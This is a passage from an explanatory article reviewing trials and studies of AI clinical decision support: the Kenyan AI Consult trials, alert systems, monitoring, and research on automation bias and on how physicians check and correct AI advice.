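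Sivaraman and colleagues conclude that evaluations on old records aren't enough, partly because doctors don't always follow an AI's recommendations. In the other half of the study, they tested how doctors used the model's advice.

### A randomised trial in Kenya

In a randomised trial, researchers don't have to reconstruct why doctors chose each treatment. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports one at 16 clinics that the company Penda Health owns in and around Nairobi. The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* describes it as one of the first randomised trials of whether generative AI improves patients' outcomes.

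The clinics rely on clinical officers, who complete a three-year diploma instead of a medical degree. The tool, AI Consult, used OpenAI's GPT-4o to check the record as a clinical officer filled it in. It showed a green light if it detected no problem, yellow for a minor one and red for a serious one, along with advice.

This was a cluster trial, in which the researchers randomised groups of patients instead of individuals. Each group consisted of one clinical officer's patients. An officer who used the tool for one patient would probably remember what they had learned from it when treating the next, so each officer had to use it for all their patients or none. Fifty-two officers had the tool and 51 didn't.

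The trial enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025, and the main analysis covered 9,347. Research assistants phoned the patients after 3 and 14 days. Two family physicians then reviewed each reported problem and decided whether the treatment had failed. Neither the callers nor the reviewers knew which group a patient was in. Treatment failure included coming back with the same symptoms, an unplanned move to emergency or higher-level care, a missed diagnosis, an inappropriate prescription and death.

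Treatment failed slightly more often with AI, in 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) compared with 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinical officers, however, the estimated odds of failure were lower with AI (odds ratio 0.77, 95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08).

This can happen when the two groups are unevenly spread across clinics. One clinic contributed 1,088 patients to the AI group and 401 to the control group, while another contributed 90 and 585. Here is an invented example with two clinics:

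| | Failures with AI | Failures without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic with healthier patients | 10 of 1,000 (1.0%) | 36 of 3,000 (1.2%) |
| Clinic with sicker patients | 90 of 3,000 (3.0%) | 40 of 1,000 (4.0%) |
| Both | 100 of 4,000 (2.5%) | 76 of 4,000 (1.9%) |

The AI group does better at each clinic but worse overall because most of its patients are at the clinic where more treatments fail. In the trial, the estimates favoured AI at 14 of the 16 clinics, although each clinic's result was very imprecise. The adjusted figure is therefore the better guide, but its interval includes 1, so the trial didn't establish a benefit. Agweyu and colleagues estimated the effect as five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a plausible range from 13 fewer to one more.

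### Fewer errors without clearly better outcomes

An earlier study of an almost identical tool at the same company had looked more encouraging. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) covered 39,849 visits between January and April 2025. Penda randomly gave the tool to half of its clinicians, and independent physicians rated the records of 5,666 visits without knowing who had used it. OpenAI paid for the study, and several of its authors work there.

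| Type of error | Reduction with AI | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Taking the patient's history | 32% | 22% to 41% |
| Choosing tests | 10% | 1% to 19% |
| Diagnosis | 16% | 7% to 24% |
| Treatment | 13% | 7% to 18% |

Eight days after the visit, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% of the others said they weren't feeling better, a difference that could be due to chance. Only about 38% of patients answered.

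In the 2026 trial, an expert panel reviewed 2,000 visits, and the odds of a better rating for the diagnosis, treatment plan and notes were each about 1.7 times as high with AI. Here too, better ratings didn't lead to clearly better outcomes, and there are several possible reasons why.

#### Too few failures to count

Agweyu and colleagues planned the trial to detect a fall in treatment failures from 2% to 1%, which would be a large effect for any advice tool. If failures instead fell by 13%, in line with the earlier drop in treatment errors, the rate would go from 2.0% to 1.74%. Detecting that change would take about 64,000 patients per group, based on the sample-size formula used earlier for strokes and the trial's own allowance of 50% extra for clustering. The actual trial had only about a 12% chance of detecting it, so the two studies don't contradict each other.

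#### Mild illness

The 2025 study's published figures imply that physicians found treatment errors in about 57% of visits without the tool, but only about 4% of the patients who answered were no better after eight days. Most of these errors evidently did no harm that a patient would notice in that time, perhaps because many coughs and fevers clear up whatever the clinician does. In the 2026 trial, 60% of patients had a fever or an infection, and the researchers excluded anyone who needed emergency care. Better advice can't prevent many treatment failures when most patients would recover anyway.

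#### Short follow-up

Treating high blood pressure prevents strokes years later, so fourteen days is too short to see the benefit. But if the tool were producing that benefit, clinicians using it should already have been diagnosing and treating more high blood pressure. With AI, they newly diagnosed it in 4.7% of adults and started treatment in 17% of those new cases, compared with 5.5% and 24% without AI. Both differences could be due to chance, but neither suggests a long-term benefit.

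#### Ratings that don't measure benefit

The physicians who rated care saw only the records. AI Consult prompted clinicians to write longer notes, and in the 2026 trial they could copy its suggestions into the record. Some of the improvement may therefore be in the notes rather than the care. The physicians in the 2025 study also often disagreed about whether a visit contained an error (κ between 0.22 and 0.29), but such disagreement usually hides a real difference rather than creating a false one, so it doesn't account for the improvement.

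Measures that depend less on writing skill showed no clear gain. In the 2026 trial, clinicians handled antibiotics correctly for 42% of patients with a high fever in the AI group and 46% in the control group. This difference, too, could be due to chance.

The outcome measures have problems too. In the 2025 study, 7.9% of patients who received an inappropriate medicine went elsewhere for care, compared with 12.3% of those who received only appropriate ones. Korom and colleagues suggest that patients were happier when they got the medicine they felt they needed. In the 2026 trial, returning with the same symptoms counted as treatment failure, so refusing an unnecessary antibiotic might have made a clinician look worse.

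#### Too little difference between the groups

Advice can only help if clinicians act on it. The trial's expert panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts and rated 92% of the advice as safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed it fully in 20% of cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%. In the 2025 study, Penda coached its staff to use the tool, and the reduction in treatment errors grew from 4% in the first month to 13% afterwards. The 2026 trial added no such encouragement.

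The trial also began four days after the 2025 study ended, so some clinicians in the trial's control group had probably used the tool already. Clinicians with the tool seemed to learn from it during the 2025 study. The share of their visits in which the first alert was red fell from 45% to 35%. If that improvement lasted after they lost access, the control group would have given better care than usual.

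The shortage of failures is enough to explain why the trial found no clear benefit. The other explanations concern the size of the benefit itself, and the data can't separate them. Agweyu and colleagues conclude that the tool was safe but didn't reduce treatment failure within 14 days, and that any benefit is probably modest. They also caution that the trial was too small to rule out rare harms. Hospital admissions and deaths totaled 14 with AI and 17 without, and detecting a modest difference in such events would take more than 100,000 patients.

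### Trials with clearer results

The clearest benefits to patients so far come from narrower systems. *AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality* (2024) reports a randomised trial with 15,965 hospital patients. Software read their electrocardiograms, which record the heart's electrical activity, and warned physicians about patients at high risk of dying. Within 90 days, 3.6% of patients in the alert group died, compared with 4.3% of the others, according to *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, a 2026 review. That is about one fewer death per 143 patients, mostly among those the software classed as high-risk. It was the only randomised trial in the review to show fewer deaths as its main result.

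The alerts identified patients to watch, but physicians chose the treatment. The trial is therefore good evidence for the warnings, but it doesn't show that an AI can choose treatments well.

Process measures can also understate a benefit. *Integrating artificial intelligence into venous thromboembolism care*, another 2026 review, describes a randomised trial by Huang and colleagues with 19,785 hospital patients. An AI system recalculated each patient's risk of a blood clot every six hours and texted doctors when it was high. Clots fell by 46%, from about 5 per 1,000 patients to just under 3, judging by the published figures. The share of patients who received preventive treatment didn't rise, and neither did the share who received the right kind, but doctors did use more mechanical methods, such as compression devices, and more intensive drug treatment. A hospital that tracked only the share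 of patients on the right treatment would have seen no improvement.

*Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Healthcare*, a systematic review, suggests that how a hospital installs a system affects the results, which differed between systems built into the normal workflow and those that only sent passive alerts. In a US study of 6,848 patients with pneumonia, Dean and colleagues reported 38% lower odds of death within 30 days.

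Future trials may show more about why such systems work. The VITAL-MD trial, described in the protocol *Clinical Effectiveness of AI-Based Cardiac Arrest Prediction System for General Ward Patients*, will test software that predicts cardiac arrests on general wards. The researchers plan to count cardiac arrests and record what staff do after an alert, such as moving a patient to intensive care sooner. By contrast, *Prospective Evaluation of a Point-of-Care Artificial Intelligence Model in Critical Care Outcomes*, from the MetroWest Artificial Intelligence Research Workgroup, describes a planned trial of LLM advice for 1,000 intensive care patients. Its main measure is a combined count of medical errors, so a good result on that measure would not show whether more patients survived.

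### What monitoring adds after launch

A trial tests one version of a system under particular conditions. GPT-4o is far behind today's best models, and Agweyu and colleagues describe their results as a benchmark for its time. A clinic that installs a newer model needs a way to tell whether that model works there.

Monitoring is a good way to find practical faults. Penda's staff watched clinicians at work and discovered that AI Consult had become too slow to be useful when many people used it at once. They rewrote the software so that answers arrived in under three seconds on average. They also tracked the share of visits that ended with a red alert unresolved. It fell from between 35% and 40% to 20% among clinicians with the tool, and stayed at about 40% among those without it.

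Penda could make that comparison because it ran the tool in shadow mode for clinicians without access. The software checked their records and stored its alerts without showing them. Any hospital could do the same before launch to check whether the alerts point to real errors. At Penda, physicians found diagnostic errors in 46% of visits that ended with a red alert about the diagnosis, 35% of those that ended with yellow and 21% of those that ended with green. For alerts about tests, however, the error rate was about 30% whatever the colour.

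Reviews of individual incidents need more caution. Staff filed five safety reports, one of them about a death, on patients whose clinicians didn't have the tool. In three of the five cases, AI Consult had produced red alerts that the clinicians couldn't see. Korom and colleagues argue that these alerts might have prevented the errors. But between 45% and 50% of all visits in that group started with a red alert, so about two or three of any five cases would have one by chance. The incidents support the tool only if the reviewers were right that the alerts identified the actual problem.

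Monitoring alone also can't show whether the system helps patients, because death rates can fall for many other reasons. A hospital can get a fairer comparison by introducing the system on different wards at different times, in random order. The wards still waiting for it serve as the control group. VITAL-MD uses this approach, called a stepped-wedge design.

### From the average to one patient

Suppose AI Consult reduces treatment failures by five per 1,000 patients. It might prevent five and cause none, or prevent 15 and cause ten. The trial would give the same result either way, because researchers can count the failures in each group but can't tell which patients would have done better in the other. AI Consult could plausibly cause some failures, since the expert panel rated the advice in 42 of the 1,000 red alerts as at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate.

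Gutman and colleagues don't think a system can give an accurate answer for every patient. They aim for advice that improves results on average, and they suggest that a system should give no recommendation when it cannot determine which treatment is better. Improving average results is a sensible goal for a hospital choosing a system, but a doctor still has to judge each recommendation she receives.

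Even an excellent trial result for the family doctor's AI system would be weak evidence that its advice for the 78-year-old woman is right. Patients with atrial fibrillation could have fewer strokes when their doctors use the system, even if it recommends 5 mg of apixaban for all of them, including the few who, like her, need 2.5 mg.

Old records could provide a more specific estimate for suggestion (a), to restart the drug. Researchers could weight the results of patients who had also had a brain haemorrhage, comparing those who restarted an anticoagulant with those who didn't. They would need to know where in the brain each patient had bled, because that affects both the doctor's choice and the risk of another bleed. If doctors had almost never restarted the drug after bleeds in the outer brain, no weighting could show how restarting it would have affected those patients.

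## What clinicians do when they check AI advice

The 78-year-old woman's family doctor could look up apixaban's label, open the cited trials, phone a pharmacist and find last year's scan report. Researchers know fairly little about how often doctors make such checks in everyday practice. Most of the evidence comes from studies of written cases, in which researchers either watched clinicians use an AI system or planted errors in its advice to see whether the clinicians noticed.

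### What observers have recorded

Rahdari, Shaikh and colleagues (2026), in *From Retrieving Information to Reasoning with AI*, watched 12 US clinicians work through two hard cases over video while thinking aloud. Both cases came from the records of transplant patients with severe infections. In one, a woman with a lung transplant, weak kidneys and a severe penicillin allergy needed an antibiotic. The researchers treated each clinician's work on each case as one encounter, which gives at most 24 encounters:

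| What clinicians did | Share of encounters |
|---|---|
| Used the LLM to look up facts, such as doses or side effects | 86% |
| Gave it plenty of detail about the case | 82% |
| Scanned the answer for a word or number instead of reading it through | 70% |
| Asked at least one follow-up question | About 40% |

One hospital doctor stated a complete antibiotic plan aloud, then asked the LLM only about the vancomycin dose for a patient with poor kidney function. The LLM gave several paragraphs, including reasons and alternative treatments, but he stopped reading at the dose. He said he was "just looking for the part that tells me if what I'm doing is okay". In this case, the doctor's account of his habits matched the recording. Other clinicians said they deliberately kept their questions narrow because they wanted to stay in control of the decision and the LLM otherwise gave them too much to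 read.

These percentages are based on small numbers, and the line between scanning and reading is partly a matter of judgement. Five AI coders helped classify the transcripts, and all five agreed on how the clinician had read the answer in only 71% of encounters. The clinicians may also have been more careful than usual because they knew researchers were watching, or less careful because no patient depended on their answers.

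Clinicians given a different task seemed to read the LLM's answers differently. Five had to write a note to a specialist about the lung transplant patient and use it as their prompt. They then checked whether the LLM had identified the main problem, and they criticised its advice. One objected to the order of its steps because the patient needed oxygen first. Writing the note may have helped, but the difference could also be because these were different people from the other seven and had more specific instructions.

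None of this shows how often clinicians open the sources. Rahdari and colleagues recorded how people read the answers but did not report how often they clicked on citations, and good public figures seem to be lacking. The companies that run these products could easily count the clicks, but the counts would reveal little about checking, since a doctor can open a paper and close it after reading the title.

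Records from real clinics are even rarer. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial in which some patients used a chatbot before seeing a specialist. The researchers worried that doctors would simply adopt the chatbot's assessments, so they tested whether software could distinguish notes by doctors whose patients had used it from notes by doctors whose patients hadn't. The software did little better than guessing. Diagnoses, tests and treatment plans didn't differ significantly between the two groups either.

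The similarity of the notes is good evidence against wholesale copying. But the notes would also look alike if the doctors had ignored the chatbot, or if its assessments mostly matched what they would have written anyway, so the trial can't show that anyone checked the chatbot's work.

### Shortcuts

The doctor with the vancomycin question was comparing the AI's answer with his own first impression. This check takes almost no time and can be effective. In the earlier invented example, the doctor and the AI agree in 86% of cases, and fewer than 2% of those shared answers are wrong. The check works because the doctor reached her view without the AI. Outside their specialty, doctors often have no view of their own to compare with the AI's answer.

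Looking for confirmation can also lead a clinician to miss correct advice. Suppose the 78-year-old woman's doctor already has 5 mg of apixaban in mind, sees "5 mg twice daily" in the first line of an answer, and stops reading. If the fourth line gives the exception for light patients with a high creatinine, the doctor will prescribe the wrong dose even though the AI supplied the correct rule.

Doctors can also decide in advance how far to trust a tool by asking it questions from their own field. Ten questions are too few to show that a tool is reliable, because one that is wrong on 5% of questions will get ten in a row right 60% of the time, and one that is wrong on 20% will do so 11% of the time. To be 95% confident that the error rate is below 5%, a doctor would need 59 correct answers and no wrong ones. Familiar questions also tend to be common ones, which an AI system is more likely to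 get right than unusual questions from another specialty.

Asking a colleague can help because they may make different mistakes. But in a quick corridor conversation, the doctor is likely to mention the AI's answer along with the question, and the colleague may only judge whether that answer sounds reasonable, which wrong answers often do.

### When the advice is wrong

*Augmentation or erosion?* summarises a well-known experiment by Dratsch and colleagues on automation bias. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a mammogram looks. They saw suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product, but the researchers had written the suggestions themselves. The first ten were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

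| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience made a large difference only when the suggestion was wrong. Even then, the most experienced radiologists misread more than half of the mammograms. A smaller study of 20 trainee radiologists, *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, also found that training protected against automation bias. The odds of this bias were about a tenth as high at the higher of two training levels, though the size of the effect is very uncertain with so few trainees. The trainees worked from written descriptions of scans, not the images.

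Unlike a mammogram rating, which is a single number, an LLM's advice can include reasons. Qazi and colleagues tested whether doctors could recognize bad ones. They recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o, a model from 2024. For half of the physicians, the researchers planted a serious error in three of the six recommendations.

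Bihorac describes one of the planted errors. A 55-year-old woman had drooping eyelids, trouble swallowing and weakness that grew worse during the day. Her blood contained antibodies typical of myasthenia gravis, a treatable disease in which the immune system disrupts the signals from nerves to muscles. The AI instead suggested amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a fatal disease of the nerves that control movement. It cited an electromyogram, a test of electrical activity in the muscles, but the case included no such test. A physician could have caught that without knowing any neurology, by comparing each fact the AI gave about the patient with the record.

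Reviewers who didn't know which advice each physician had received scored the reasoning. The preprint, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, gives these results:

| | Sound advice on all six cases | Errors in three of six |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% |
| Right diagnosis listed first | 90.5% | 76.1% |

After statistical adjustment, the difference in reasoning scores was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The averages understate the effect of flawed advice because they include three cases where the advice was sound. If the physicians given flawed advice did as well as the others on those three cases, they scored about 62% on the three with flawed advice, a drop of 23 points. Some may not have looked at the flawed advice, since only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT,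 according to NEJM Clinician.

Half of the answers to hard cases contained errors, far more than a doctor would see in practice. If the advice were seriously wrong 5% of the time, which is near the top of the range for clinical products in the NOHARM safety test, a loss of 23 points on those cases would lower the average score by only about one point. The drop could be larger, because people who rarely see errors probably look less hard for them. A small drop in the average could also include serious harm to individual patients, such as the one with myasthenia gravis.

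All 44 physicians had taken the course, so the trial can't show whether the training helped. It also had no group working without AI, so it can't show that flawed advice is worse than none. An older study by Jabbour and colleagues made that comparison. Bihorac reports that the study had 457 US clinicians assess patients with acute respiratory failure, and that their accuracy was 11.3 percentage points lower with predictions from a deliberately biased imaging model than without AI.

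Doctors can keep trusting bad AI advice even after seeing results that contradict it. The Russian medical news article *Врачи продолжали доверять ошибочным подсказкам искусственного интеллекта вопреки данным о выздоровлении* (Хусаинов, 2026) describes two online experiments by Vinas, Blanco and Matute with 223 physicians in total. The physicians imagined treating a rare disease with an unproven drug. An AI labelled each fictitious patient as more or less likely to respond, and the physician decided whether to give the drug, then saw whether the patient had recovered. Many physicians kept following wrong labels when the recoveries contradicted them. In one experiment, participants failed to notice that the drug had no effect.

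That kind of mistake is easy to make. Suppose seven in ten patients recover with or without a drug. A doctor who gives it to nearly everyone sees most of them recover, and has too few untreated patients to notice that they recover just as often.

#### A warning light for doubtful answers

A follow-up trial from June 2026, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested a remedy. Seventy-two physicians with AI training worked through six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The recommendations for three of the cases contained planted errors. Half of the physicians also saw two cues, ChatGPT's average accuracy on a benchmark and an accuracy rating for each recommendation. The rating was the average from three LLMs of different families, shown as a number and a traffic light. Physicians who saw the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher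 than those who didn't (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

The result is encouraging, because software can produce such a rating in seconds and it shows a busy doctor where to look. But planted errors may be unusually easy for other LLMs to spot, since the researchers made them up and they aren't necessarily mistakes that LLMs tend to make. In Wind and colleagues' radiology test, the models sometimes all chose the same wrong option. A rating based on models like those could show a green light beside an error that they share.

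Some clinicians in Rahdari and colleagues' study disliked numerical ratings. One said that a confidence of 63% didn't correspond to any decision she makes. Others wanted the system to name one option or to state whether their plan was acceptable. A traffic light may suit these clinicians better than a percentage, but the trial tested both together, so it's unclear which helped.

### Bad advice from people

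Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu, replying to Qazi and colleagues, argue that wrong advice from people does similar harm. They think how closely doctors check an AI system should depend on how accurate it is compared with human advisers and whether it makes different errors. The trial can't refute this, because it compared flawed AI advice only with sound AI advice, not with flawed advice from a colleague.

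Their point about accuracy holds if doctors accept bad advice equally often from either source. Suppose a colleague is wrong in 10% of cases, an AI is wrong in 5%, and the doctor follows half of the wrong advice from each. The colleague's advice then leads to five bad decisions per 100 cases, and the AI's to two or three. In this example, a doctor who checks only the AI's advice would do better to check the colleague's instead.

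A clinician already knows how people tend to go wrong, so it matters whether an AI system's errors are different. She may know that a particular colleague is unreliable on drug doses, or hear hesitation in his voice. An AI system can make a mistake that no colleague would make, such as citing a test that nobody ran, and state it as confidently as everything else. Unfamiliar errors can therefore call for a different kind of checking even when they are rarer. An AI system also advises thousands of doctors at once, so an error it makes consistently can reach far more patients than one colleague's repeated mistake.

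Some evidence suggests that doctors treat AI and specialist advice alike. *Doctors Trust AI Consultation Advice as Much as Human Advice, Study Finds* (2026) describes a randomised study in which internal medicine faculty judged consultation advice, the kind a specialist gives about another doctor's patient. They rated AI-generated advice as highly as specialists' advice, and adopted its recommendations at nearly the same rate whether they thought it came from an AI or a specialist.

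So an "AI" label may not make doctors much more deferential or suspicious. But similar adoption rates for advice with and without the label can't show whether doctors judged the advice on its content, as they should, or accepted anything that looked like a competent consultation.

Clinicians can also be too suspicious of AI advice. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), a randomised trial, access to GPT-4 didn't significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning compared with conventional resources. Sivaraman and colleagues cite the trial as an example of doctors making too little use of accurate advice. GPT-4 is much weaker than current models, so a doctor who habitually ignores AI advice today probably misses more useful help than one did then.

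### What explanations do

An AI's explanation should make an error easier to find, because a doctor can examine the reasons as well as the answer. It can also make a wrong answer more convincing. A large study by Xu and colleagues, published in *Nature Medicine* on August 4, 2026, found both effects, which depended on who read the explanation.

Nearly 800 people, from members of the public to primary care physicians, assessed skin conditions with an AI tool that explained its reasoning in plain language. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an account of the study from the lead author's department, Columbia DBMI, reports that with LLM explanations, laypeople's accuracy rose by about 13% when the AI was right and fell by about 21% when it was wrong. Medical students were noticeably more likely than experienced physicians to follow wrong advice. Physicians' accuracy held steady even when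 the AI gave a convincing rationale for its error, but they deferred to the AI more if they saw its answer before forming their own.

The figures for laypeople may be less bad in practice than they look. If both are percentage points measured from the same baseline, the gain outweighs the loss as long as the AI is right more than 62% of the time (21 ÷ (13 + 21)). An AI that accurate, with explanations, would help the public on average, but its remaining errors would do more harm.

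Xu suggests that experts can test an explanation against what they already know, whereas people with less experience may treat it as part of the evidence. This would account for the results of *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration* (Teng, Tan and colleagues, 2026), a randomised trial with 111 novice medical students. Misleading explanations significantly lowered the students' diagnostic accuracy, but correct ones did not significantly improve it compared with no explanation.

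Explanations that point to part of an image have had mixed results. Jabbour and colleagues showed some clinicians which areas of the chest X-ray the biased model had used. The clinicians could in principle have seen that the model was relying on something irrelevant, but the highlighted areas did little to restore their accuracy. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2024), 76 dermatologists were more accurate when they saw explanations as well as the AI's predictions than when they saw predictions alone. The improvement was not clearly related to their level of experience.

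The dermatologists were judging skin lesions, which they do every day, and the explanations resembled those a dermatologist would give. That could be why the explanations helped, but the comparison averages results across the AI's right and wrong predictions, so it doesn't show whether the explanations made its errors easier to catch.

Doctors who ask an AI system about another specialty know far more medicine than a layperson, but they may have little experience with the question they are asking. The primary care physicians in Xu's study coped well with skin conditions, which they see all the time. A family doctor seldom has to decide about anticoagulants after a brain haemorrhage, so she may respond to a fluent explanation on that subject more like the students did.

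### How physicians improved on poor advice

In most of these experiments, a doctor succeeds by accepting good advice and rejecting bad advice. Doctors can also change the advice, which Sivaraman and colleagues studied using the sepsis model that scored well on old records overall but less well in complex cases.

Between October and December 2025, 228 US critical care physicians each chose treatments for four to six complex cases. They decided how much fluid to give or whether to remove it with a diuretic, and whether to use vasopressors. Five specialists who didn't see the AI's advice had rated each case's 14 to 16 possible treatments from 1 (most likely to harm the patient) to 7 (most likely to help). The researchers counted the highest-rated treatments as optimal, one to four per case.

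Each physician handled one case without AI. For the rest, the researchers randomly assigned each physician one kind of advice: a single recommended treatment, two or three options to consider, or one to three options to avoid. The researchers had expected the less directive kinds to protect physicians from relying too heavily on bad advice.

| Advice | Optimal choices | Optimal choices if physicians had always followed the advice |
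|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% | – |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| Options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

Physicians did best with the single recommendation, although following it every time would have produced poor results. Those who received it did significantly better than those who saw options to avoid. Their estimated odds of making an optimal choice were also 1.69 times those of unaided physicians, but that difference could be due to chance, since the p-value was 0.077 after correction for comparing several groups, above the usual limit of 0.05.

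#### Small changes to the plan

To see how physicians used the advice, the researchers arranged the treatments in a grid of four fluid options by three vasopressor options. A physician's plan was adjacent to the AI's if it matched on one treatment and was one step away on the other. For example, the AI might recommend up to a litre of fluid and no vasopressor, and the physician might give the fluid and start one vasopressor.

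| Physician's plan | Without AI | With a single recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| The AI's plan, all cases | 8.0% | 26.8% |
| An adjacent plan, when the advice was good | 48.7% | 21.3% |
| An adjacent plan, when the advice was poor | 25.5% | 38.8% |

The recommendation made physicians more likely to choose exactly the AI's plan, and this shift was not clearly smaller when the advice was poor. In this respect they showed the same weakness as the physicians in Qazi's trial. But they also moved to adjacent plans more often when the advice was poor and less often when it was good. The increase with poor advice alone could be chance (p = 0.09), but the difference between good and poor advice was too large to be chance. Many physicians accepted the AI's advice on fluid but changed the vasopressor. *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, an earlier study of sepsis advice, found a similar pattern. In the Kenyan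 trial of AI Consult, too, clinicians most often followed red alerts in part.

When the advice was poor, plans adjacent to the AI's recommendation were optimal far more often than plans further away. This helps to explain how the physicians improved on the advice, but in these cases the best treatment must often have been close to the AI's recommendation, so a small correction was enough. If the AI had been badly wrong, an adjacent plan would usually have been wrong too. The study's six cases are too few to show how often the AI's errors are small or large.

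Physicians didn't respond as selectively to the other formats. Those shown a list of options to consider were more likely to choose one (38.5%, compared with 15.6% without AI), with no clear difference between good and poor lists. When a poor list of options to avoid included high-quality treatments, physicians avoided those too, choosing the listed treatments 4.1% of the time, compared with 15.5% without AI.

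Sivaraman and colleagues think a single recommendation works better because it is simple to read and makes physicians reconsider the patient when it conflicts with their own plan. The physicians' comments give this some support. Seven wrote that the AI had made them think harder or reassess the case, and five of those had received single recommendations. One felt as if someone were watching and judging the decision. Several who saw options to consider complained of confusing or conflicting suggestions. Twenty-three physicians said they would rather see what to do than what to avoid.

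Only 158 physicians left comments, and seven is a small share of them. People also often can't report accurately what changed their minds. The physicians' choices are better evidence than their comments that the advice affected them. The explanation for that effect is still a reasonable guess.

Most of these physicians were lung and critical care specialists at academic hospitals. They treat sepsis regularly, which probably helped them see which half of a plan to keep. With an unfamiliar disease, they might have made just as many changes but with less success.

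The 78-year-old woman's doctor could improve the AI system's advice in the same way, by accepting the suggestion to restart apixaban but correcting the dose to 2.5 mg. But if last year's bleed was in the outer part of the brain, it may be better to give no anticoagulant. Correcting the dose won't lead the doctor to reconsider whether to restart the drug, and having found one error, she may feel she has already checked the advice.

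## Where no available check settles the question

The family doctor can correct the apixaban dose in minutes because the label gives a rule and the patient's record has the numbers. No such rule exists for restarting the drug, and most clinical decisions fall between these two cases. The table shows whether, and how soon, each check can expose a wrong AI suggestion for six kinds of decision. The entries are rough and assume the doctor does the check properly.

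| Decision | Guideline or label | Linked sources | Second read | Later test or patient outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug dose | Yes, in minutes | Yes, in minutes | Yes, in minutes to hours | Rarely |
| Imaging finding | No | No | Often, in minutes to days | Days if there is a biopsy, months or years for a missed finding |
| Rare diagnosis | Sometimes, in minutes | Sometimes, in an hour or more | Often, in days to weeks | Days to weeks if a definitive test exists |
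| Treatment with several diseases present | Drug interactions, but rarely the overall balance | Partly, in hours | Sometimes, in days to weeks | Rarely |
| Long-term prevention | Often, in minutes | Partly, in an hour or more | Sometimes, in days to weeks | No |
| End-of-life choice | Errors of fact only, in minutes | Errors of fact only, in an hour or more | Errors of fact and omissions, in hours to days | No |

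Guidelines don't help with checking an imaging finding because they cover what to do about a lung nodule, not whether the shadow on a particular scan is one. A rare diagnosis can be simple to confirm even when it is hard to think of. If an AI system suggests Addison's disease, in which the adrenal glands make too little hormone, blood tests before and after an injection will usually settle the matter within days, so the doctor hardly needs to trust the AI. The last three rows are harder to check, for several reasons.

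### Why the checks run out

Sometimes no guideline applies. Trials often exclude people with several serious illnesses, so guideline panels have little evidence on how to treat them. An AI system will usually still give an answer, perhaps based on the guideline for the most similar condition. A doctor who finds no guideline recommendation for the advice learns that it is an extrapolation, but not whether it is wrong.

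Experts may also disagree. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026), US physicians compared pairs of AI answers to questions in their own specialties. When two physicians judged the same pair on a five-point scale, their ratings were within one point of each other about three-quarters of the time, compared with 52% if both had chosen at random. A version of kappa that gives partial credit for near misses was between 0.23 and 0.38 on four of the five qualities they rated, and 0.09 on how easy the answer was to verify. Some of this disagreement probably arose because the two answers were about equally good.

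Suppose 60% of stroke specialists would restart an anticoagulant in a given patient. If the AI advises restarting it, a second opinion has a 60% chance of supporting that advice, whether or not the advice is right. Asking more specialists is useful for seeing how opinion divides, but the majority can be wrong.

Sometimes people can't see what software has detected in an image. The software may estimate a risk from an electrocardiogram or a mammogram that looks normal to every clinician. A radiologist who looks at the mammogram again and sees nothing has neither confirmed nor refuted the estimate, and has no visible spot to biopsy.

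A clinician working outside her own field can open the guideline and check that the AI quoted it correctly, but she may not know which missing fact would change the answer. A family doctor who has never managed a brain haemorrhage might not think to ask where in the brain it was.

Some choices also depend on what the patient wants. Suppose a man with advanced cancer can either go home or have chemotherapy, which on average gives patients like him two more months of life, much of it in hospital. His doctor can check the two-month figure, but she can't say whether a recommendation for chemotherapy is right or wrong until she knows how he would rather spend the time. She can at least notice if the AI system recommended it without any information about his wishes.

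### When a check is worth the time

A check pays when:

chance of error × chance of finding it × harm avoided > cost of the check

It's hard to put harm and a doctor's time in the same units. One way round this is to calculate how much time it takes to catch one error, then ask whether preventing that error is worth it:

time to catch one error = time per check ÷ (chance of error × chance of finding it)

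Here are two invented examples:

| | Apixaban dose, checked against the label | Cream for dry skin, checked against the trials |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of error | 5% | 5% |
| Chance of finding it | 95% | 50% |
| Time per check | 2 minutes | 20 minutes |
| Time to catch one error | 42 minutes | 13 hours 20 minutes |
| Harm avoided | A wrong dose of an anticoagulant | Another week of itching |

Most wrong doses do no lasting damage. Suppose one in 50 patients on the wrong dose has a major bleed that the right dose would have prevented. The doctor then has to catch 50 errors to prevent one bleed, which takes about 35 hours of checking. That is still worth the time because a major bleed can kill. It is not worth spending 13 hours to spare one patient a week of itching, especially as she can come back for a different cream.

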